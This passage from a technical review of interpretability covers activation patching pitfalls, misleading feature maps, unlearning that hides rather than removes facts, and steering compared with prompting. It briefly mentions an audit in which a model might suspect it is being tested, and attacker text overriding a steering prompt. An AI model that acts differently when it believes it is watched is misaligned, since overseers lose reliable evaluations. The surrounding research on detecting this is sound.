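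This objection is weaker than it looks. Patching along a direction normally requires scaling the remaining part back to length 1, and with that scaling both directions give an output of 5 and pass. The test cannot separate the two cases in the toy network because the network has a single output, so the remaining part always points along (0, 2, 1). GPT-2's MLP has 768 connected dimensions, so the remaining part can point in different directions, which the test can distinguish.

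Two of their other objections are stronger. First, the suspicious direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues would call that a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a direction that removes nearly half the preference still matters, because several parts of a model usually share a signal. But a researcher who required the answer to flip, as in the swaps described earlier, would have rejected this one. Second, in the fact experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so a direction that only returns the donor's answer would pass.

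Overfitting doesn't explain the result for names, because the test sentences used new names and templates. The result with random weights is also hard to reconcile with a real representation, because those weights contain no learned information about names. Makelov and colleagues concede that a trained MLP might contain two relevant directions whose effects normally cancel. They doubt it because their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP between two parts of a model that pass a signal through the residual stream.

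The remedy is to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to prefer directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that position goes through it. It also helps to check where the direction gets its value; the heads that supply the position signal write along the residual-stream direction.

### Activations the model never produces

The toy network never reaches the state (3, 2, 1) without a patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions also often push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

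In a real model, nobody knows which successes depend on a silent pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b)$$

where *x* is the input to a later MLP, *u* is a direction and *b* is slightly above the highest reading on any test prompt. If the reading never exceeds 6 and *b* is 6.5, the unit stays silent on every prompt, but an intervention that pushes the reading to 8 activates it at 1.5. The researchers could then switch the planted units off and check which successful interventions stopped working.

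On a task of choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism usually produced activations closer to normal than genuine successes did. The wrong-mechanism success was farther from its nearest normal activation in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A researcher who used the obvious check, discarding the activations farthest from normal, would therefore have kept the wrong ones.

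Their own test looks further along in the network. It repeats the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer:

$$\text{hidden contribution} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{\text{typical margin in ordinary runs}}$$

Here *m* is the model's preference for the answer it gave under the intervention. If *m* falls from 4 to 1 and a typical margin is 5, the hidden contribution is 0.6. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Also checking combinations helped on some models and tasks but not others, so this case is still unsolved.

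Training a direction makes the problem worse because gradient descent uses any pathway that produces the target output. When the planted pathways were present during training, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on ones that the test could detect. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neuron activity outside the normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a subject-verb agreement task, where about 30 per cent of DAS's successes relied on such activity when the researchers barred the method from using the genuine direction. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia cover only what the test can detect, on tasks with two possible answers. They provide little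 evidence about strong steering, such as clamping the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

To swap a variable that lies along a direction, researchers first rotate the activation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function, which could also find variables that lie along a curve. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the function, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses.

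The proof relies on a few assumptions that roughly hold for language models. In particular, different inputs must still produce different activations at every layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to any given output. The function can then work like a codebook, identifying the input from the activation and, after the swap, supplying an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The function itself computes that answer, and the network only has to turn the final activation into a word.

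In practice, researchers have to train such a function on a limited number of examples, but this proved feasible. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Pythia models solve the name task by first working out the order of the names. With flexible functions, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer function scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Simple rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

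When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible maps scored poorly, which suggests that they had memorised details of the training examples. Researchers should test a map on new names or topics, and run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the model stores the variable along straight directions. If the variable lies on a curve, a low score would not be evidence against the algorithm. A high score also can't establish that straight directions are the right description, since the method considers no others. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that rotations track the model's ability better than flexible functions do, but they can't give a formal reason to prefer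 rotations. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may also have learned part of the task.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Many explanations can fit a network even when the map between network and explanation is of a fixed and modest kind. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every swap.

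Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of successful placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation either.

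Two explanations can survive the same tests. Suppose one neuron detects "A but not B", another detects "B but not A", and a third combines them with either OR or XOR. These rules give different outputs only when both detectors are on, which never happens on a real input. An experimenter can distinguish the rules by forcing both detectors on, but that puts the network in an unnatural state, where its response may reveal nothing about how it normally works. Keeping activations close to normal can therefore conflict with ruling out rival explanations.

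These counts probably overstate the problem for careful work on larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a circuit can easily give the right outputs. A circuit also counted as perfect if it gave those outputs by itself, without any test like Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria like that one. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody has counted the alternatives for a circuit in a language model, because there are far too many to check.

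If all the surviving explanations predict the same effect for the changes someone plans to make, that person can use any of them, but would still have to choose among them to know which algorithm the network runs.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new text activated the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a further control, the researchers gave each word a new random starting vector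 every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This probably happens because a random network still preserves information about which word it received. An SAE can find a feature that fires on "because", and the description "fires on *because*" will be accurate, but it describes the text more than anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2 probably produced high-scoring descriptions for the same reason.

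One measure did separate the two kinds of model. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word *i*, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of the words a feature fires on is 0 if it fires on a single word and 2 if it fires equally on four. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high description score is no evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

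An untrained network makes a good baseline because it removes everything the model learned but keeps the architecture, the text and the researcher's method. It also exposed the problem with flexible maps, and random MLP weights exposed the problem with patching. The baseline is less helpful for steering, because a random language model writes nonsense whether or not it is steered. Heap and colleagues tested only descriptions and reconstructions, so their results don't show how often steering with a feature from a trained model is misleading. Random directions in the trained model remain the better control for steering.

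### A suppressed answer mistaken for removed knowledge

A model that stops giving an answer after an intervention may still have the knowledge, because the intervention may only block a late step that turns the knowledge into words. Steering against a feature has this weakness, and so do many methods of "unlearning", which aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) points out that steering or editing SAE features can make a model express information less without removing it from the activations.

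*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested how well researchers can distinguish language models that still contain facts they no longer give from models that never learned them. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then made versions that no longer gave the birthplaces but were known to still contain them. Their answers were almost indistinguishable from those of models that had never learned the birthplaces, but researchers could distinguish the two groups using probes and other internal tests.

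When Kaleem applied those internal tests to established unlearning methods, probes no longer found the facts, but the models could relearn them faster than a model that had never known them. A single internal test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of removal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) similarly distinguishes among a small output, recoverable information, and a weakened contribution inside the network.

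The outputs did contain one sign of suppression. Never having learned someone's birthplace shouldn't make a model rank the true city below the others, but the unlearned models gave it a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. Part of this drop was general damage, since the unlearned models also gave lower probabilities to answers about people they had never learned about, but the drop was larger for the facts they were supposed to forget. These were small models and simple facts, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. The comparison with a never-taught model is still worth making wherever training one is feasible.

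### What more interventions can settle

More experiments can expose several of these errors. Patching the whole component can reveal an unused route, and holding later neurons in their normal range can reveal some abnormal routes. Further tests can also refute a claim that knowledge is gone, but they can't fully establish it, because a later test might still find the knowledge.

Testing more swaps doesn't help when the map is unrestricted, since the theorem guarantees that some map will pass them all. The researcher has to assume something about how the model stores information, such as that it uses linear directions, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. More interventions can help decide between rival circuits, as long as the circuits would produce different results. If those differences appear only in a state the network never enters on its own, the researcher must also decide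 whether its behaviour there counts as evidence.

Finding features without labels also requires assumptions. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover the underlying variables from unlabelled data without some additional structure. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, gets this structure by training on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary separately, though not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it recovers only a mixture of the two, however many pairs the researcher collects.

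## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball in every reply can ask it to, or fine-tune it on replies that mention baseball. Steering isn't yet good enough to compete with these methods for most everyday uses. Prompting usually changes the output about as much as steering does, with less damage to its quality, and requires no access to the model's activations. But a low steering score is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that a direction stands for baseball, because a wrong label, a badly chosen strength or a mistaken judge can also lower the score.

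### AxBench

Most of these comparisons use the AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). For each of four model layers, it has 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Two of the layers are in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and two are in the 9-billion-parameter version. Each concept comes with 72 example replies that express it and 72 that don't, from which the other methods can learn.

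In the steering test, the model answers ten general instructions for each concept, at 14 strengths. A judge model rates every reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (*c*), how relevant it is to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}, \qquad \text{or 0 if any rating is 0}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give zero, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent reply about baseball that ignores the user's question therefore scores zero, as does a good answer that never mentions baseball.

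Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five. They also tested how well most methods detect a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
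| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

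The result for prompting seems solid, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on the larger model and got 1.079, compared with the original 1.075. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, while LoReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a change to the activations. Because LoReFT also works on activations and still ranks above the low-scoring methods further down the table, their scores don't reflect a general limit on working with activations.

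In another case of the predict/control discrepancy, the probe was one of the best methods for detecting the concept but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept, instead of by their labels, likewise made detection much better but did not improve steering.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels can hurt SAEs, even though it might seem to favour them. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to wooden bats, a prompt that asks for baseball still works, but steering with the feature fails. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect the automatically generated labels, which tend to describe single words. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that many of the concepts are very narrow and that the instructions were not designed to test them.

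### Relabelling the features

Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much the labels matter by replacing them with tags that users gave their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it fires, then chose the tag that this share predicted best. A feature that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere gets that label. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores and used the 50 best matches from each forum.

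With the new labels, feature steering on several forums scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference (roughly 0.6 on the larger Gemma) but below prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the features largely had the effects expected from their new labels. The remaining shortfall came from less relevant or less fluent replies.

The comparison with LoRA gives the SAEs an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these simpler concepts than on AxBench's, and LoRA might have done so too. Their method also keeps the features that best match some tag, whereas AxBench tests concepts fixed in advance. Someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among the 50. The method also steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly.

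Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature, and Wu and colleagues state that they did the same for each concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless describe this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. A clearer difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 instructions to choose each strength, while AxBench used five, which should make Jørgensen and Hansen's choices less noisy.

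More surprisingly, removing the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly, even though the remaining steps consider only what activates a feature. Arad and colleagues had found that what activates a feature is a poor predictor of what it does. Perhaps the tags capture broad topics, for which activation and effect agree better than for single words.

Some of the low scores were the judge's mistakes. With an "ornithology" feature raised, the model began a biography of Walt Disney by describing him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches. The judge scored this 0 for ornithology. It also gave 0 for "cavalry" to a reply that turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and 0 for "Spain" to code with a comment in Spanish. In another case the feature's label was probably wrong, because raising an "equipment" feature produced advice about shoes. A small trial with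 Danish students found no clear bias in the judge.

### The trade-off between success and coherence

Bhalla and colleagues measured control and coherence separately, because a single overall score hides how much coherence is lost to gain control. They steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts like "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". They measured control by the intervention success rate, which is the share of replies that contain the topic's word. A judge model rated coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

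As steering strength increases, the success rate rises and then levels off, while coherence falls until the model only repeats itself. It is therefore useful to compare the methods' coherence at the same success rate. Prompting did best. The logit lens and a variant called the tuned lens came next, getting the word into roughly 50 to 60 per cent of replies at close to normal coherence. SAEs, probes and difference-in-means vectors did worse, although the probes had classified their test sentences perfectly. ReFT-r1 was competitive with the lenses on the only model for which it was available.

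To make a model mention yoga using the logit lens, Bhalla and colleagues convert an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, raise the score for "yoga" above all the others, and convert the result back into an activation. This method has an advantage in a test that only checks for the word "yoga". It helps much less with concepts that a few words can't capture, and they couldn't use it to make a model write in French. On French, religion and gendered language, prompting generally did best, and no internal method worked consistently across models.

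The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues didn't add the reconstruction error back after editing a feature. They themselves blame noisy labels for the SAEs' results. For example, they found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes represented beans.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt works by changing a model's activations too, so it should be possible to copy the change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method learns how hard to push at each token:

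$$h' = h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* determine its strength at each token from the activation *h*. If *w*·*h* + *b* is −1 at one token and 3 at the next, and α is 1, the method adds nothing at the first and 3*z* at the second. Training adjusts *z*, *w* and *b* until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces.

A-PSR, a version of this method that acts on every layer, beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 with the smaller Gemma and 1.120 against 1.075 with the larger one. The lead was small on the larger model, and on the smaller one the replies became noticeably less relevant. Prompting was well ahead when the larger model had to follow instructions about format, with 85.7 per cent accuracy against 71.9 per cent for the best steering method. For some of those instructions, one direction per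 layer couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including this one, and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety. On both sizes of Gemma, no steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. The table gives results for the smaller model on English instructions, as changes from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2.

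| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than either prompt, and users can adjust its strength, which is hard to do with a prompt. The overall side-effect score weights eleven measures equally, so someone who cares about only a few of them might choose a different method. Difference in means, the easiest vector to build, compares badly on any weighting because it reduces relevance and fluency by nearly as much as it increases concept expression.

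*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a similar trade-off with one feature-steering method. On Llama 8B, the behaviour score was 3.33 with steering and 2.98 with prompting, but steering also made the model worse at its tasks, while simple prompting did not.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

Steering can have a positive average effect and still fail on many prompts. Suppose it raises a model's preference for the intended answer by 3 on each of 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on each of another 40. The average effect is an increase of 1.4, but steering moves the model away from the intended answer on 40 per cent of the prompts.

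In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors for two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets about traits and opinions. They added the vectors at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and for each question fitted a line relating strength to the model's preference for the intended answer. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that increasing the strength reduced that preference.

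Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to move about half the answers the wrong way, so a result near 50 per cent means that the vector has no consistent effect on that dataset, not that it reverses the behaviour. A shift the wrong way also doesn't necessarily change the answer the model gives.

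For some datasets, a large part of the variation was explained by whether the intended answer was A or B and whether it was Yes or No, which had nothing to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the intended answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, but some vectors still worked much better when it was B, and others when it was A. So balancing the data, which removed genre from the film-review vector, doesn't guarantee that a vector works equally well in every format. A researcher who tested only questions where the intended answer was B could conclude that a vector controls the behaviour when it only makes the model more likely to answer B.

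Steering vectors usually still worked when instructions were added to the prompt, but not perfectly. They worked less well when the new prompt had already changed how the model behaved. This is a problem for practical use, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

Braun and colleagues found a warning sign that researchers can check before steering. Each pair of examples gives a difference *d*<sub>i</sub> between two activations, and the steering vector *s* is the average of these differences. One can then measure how well the pairs agree with it:

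$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, s)$$

For example, one dataset might have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another (3, 4) and (3, −4). The steering vector is (3, 0) for both, but the agreement is 0.95 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Adding (3, 0) to an activation without the behaviour gives a result that is 1 away from the matching activation with the behaviour in the first dataset, and 4 away in the second. In the experiments, datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

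Braun (2025) concludes in his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The evidence fits that view but doesn't establish it, because low agreement could also come from poor examples or from a label that covers several behaviours. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt it in *Aggregate and conquer*. At each layer, they trained a nonlinear classifier, extracted the direction that most affected its prediction and added that direction. This steered models towards some concepts for which earlier contrastive methods had failed. Each layer still received only a fixed vector, so in those cases a better choice of directions, applied at more layers, was enough.

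### A real cause and a useful tool

Benchmarks like AxBench mix the question of whether a feature causes the model to express a concept with the question of whether steering with that feature is a good way to get useful text, and the two can have different answers.

Jørgensen and Hansen raised a "China" feature and asked Gemma what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the reply 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was zero. The reply is useless as travel advice, but like Golden Gate Claude's replies about the bridge, it is good evidence that the feature can change what the model writes about. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage". The damage makes steering less useful in a product, but researchers can still learn from it in an experiment.

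The logit lens, by contrast, can find a "yoga" direction without anyone examining how the model processes text about yoga. Steering along this direction brings yoga into many replies and leaves them readable, so it works as a tool for simple topics. But it could work just as well if the model never used that direction to process text about yoga. Bhalla and colleagues found that the lens directions were nearly at right angles to the SAE directions for the same topics, even when both steered successfully. They suggest that the lenses capture the upcoming word and the SAEs capture the text already read. Both could then be real, but successful steering wouldn't show which of them the model relies on.

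A researcher deciding whether to use a feature should compare its overall score with that of a good prompt. The concept rating is more informative for testing the hypothesis about the feature, as long as the researcher also runs the usual controls. A low concept rating counts as evidence against the hypothesis only if the feature fails at several steering strengths while the text stays readable, the concept could plausibly come up in response to the prompts, and someone has read enough replies to trust the judge.

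### When changing activations has an advantage

Steering is most useful when a prompt would change the thing being tested. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, telling the model that a situation was real might have made it suspect a test, because people rarely say this in real situations. Suppressing directions adds no text to the prompt. It may also have side effects, but they differ from those of a prompt, so a result found with both methods is more convincing than one found with only one of them.

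Some models also can't follow a prompt. Bhalla and colleagues had to leave prompting out of their tests on GPT-2 Small, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. Even when a model can follow instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte point out that an attacker's text can override a steering prompt. An attacker can't simply tell the model to ignore a change to its activations, because the change isn't in the text, but this doesn't make it immune to attack.

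Steering and prompting can also work together. When Heyman and Vandeputte added steering at a single layer to prompts about format, the share of replies that followed the instruction rose in all four models:

| Model | Prompt only | Prompt and steering | Change in coherence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
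| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

In image generators, internal control can also be aimed at one region with a mask, as in the red-dress edits.

Directions inside the model are already competitive for detecting concepts. On AxBench, difference in means detected them slightly better than a judge model that read the text (0.942 against 0.929). It needs only one dot product per token, on activations the model computes anyway. A developer could therefore use a direction to detect when a conversation turns to a forbidden topic, and a prompt to tell the model how to respond.
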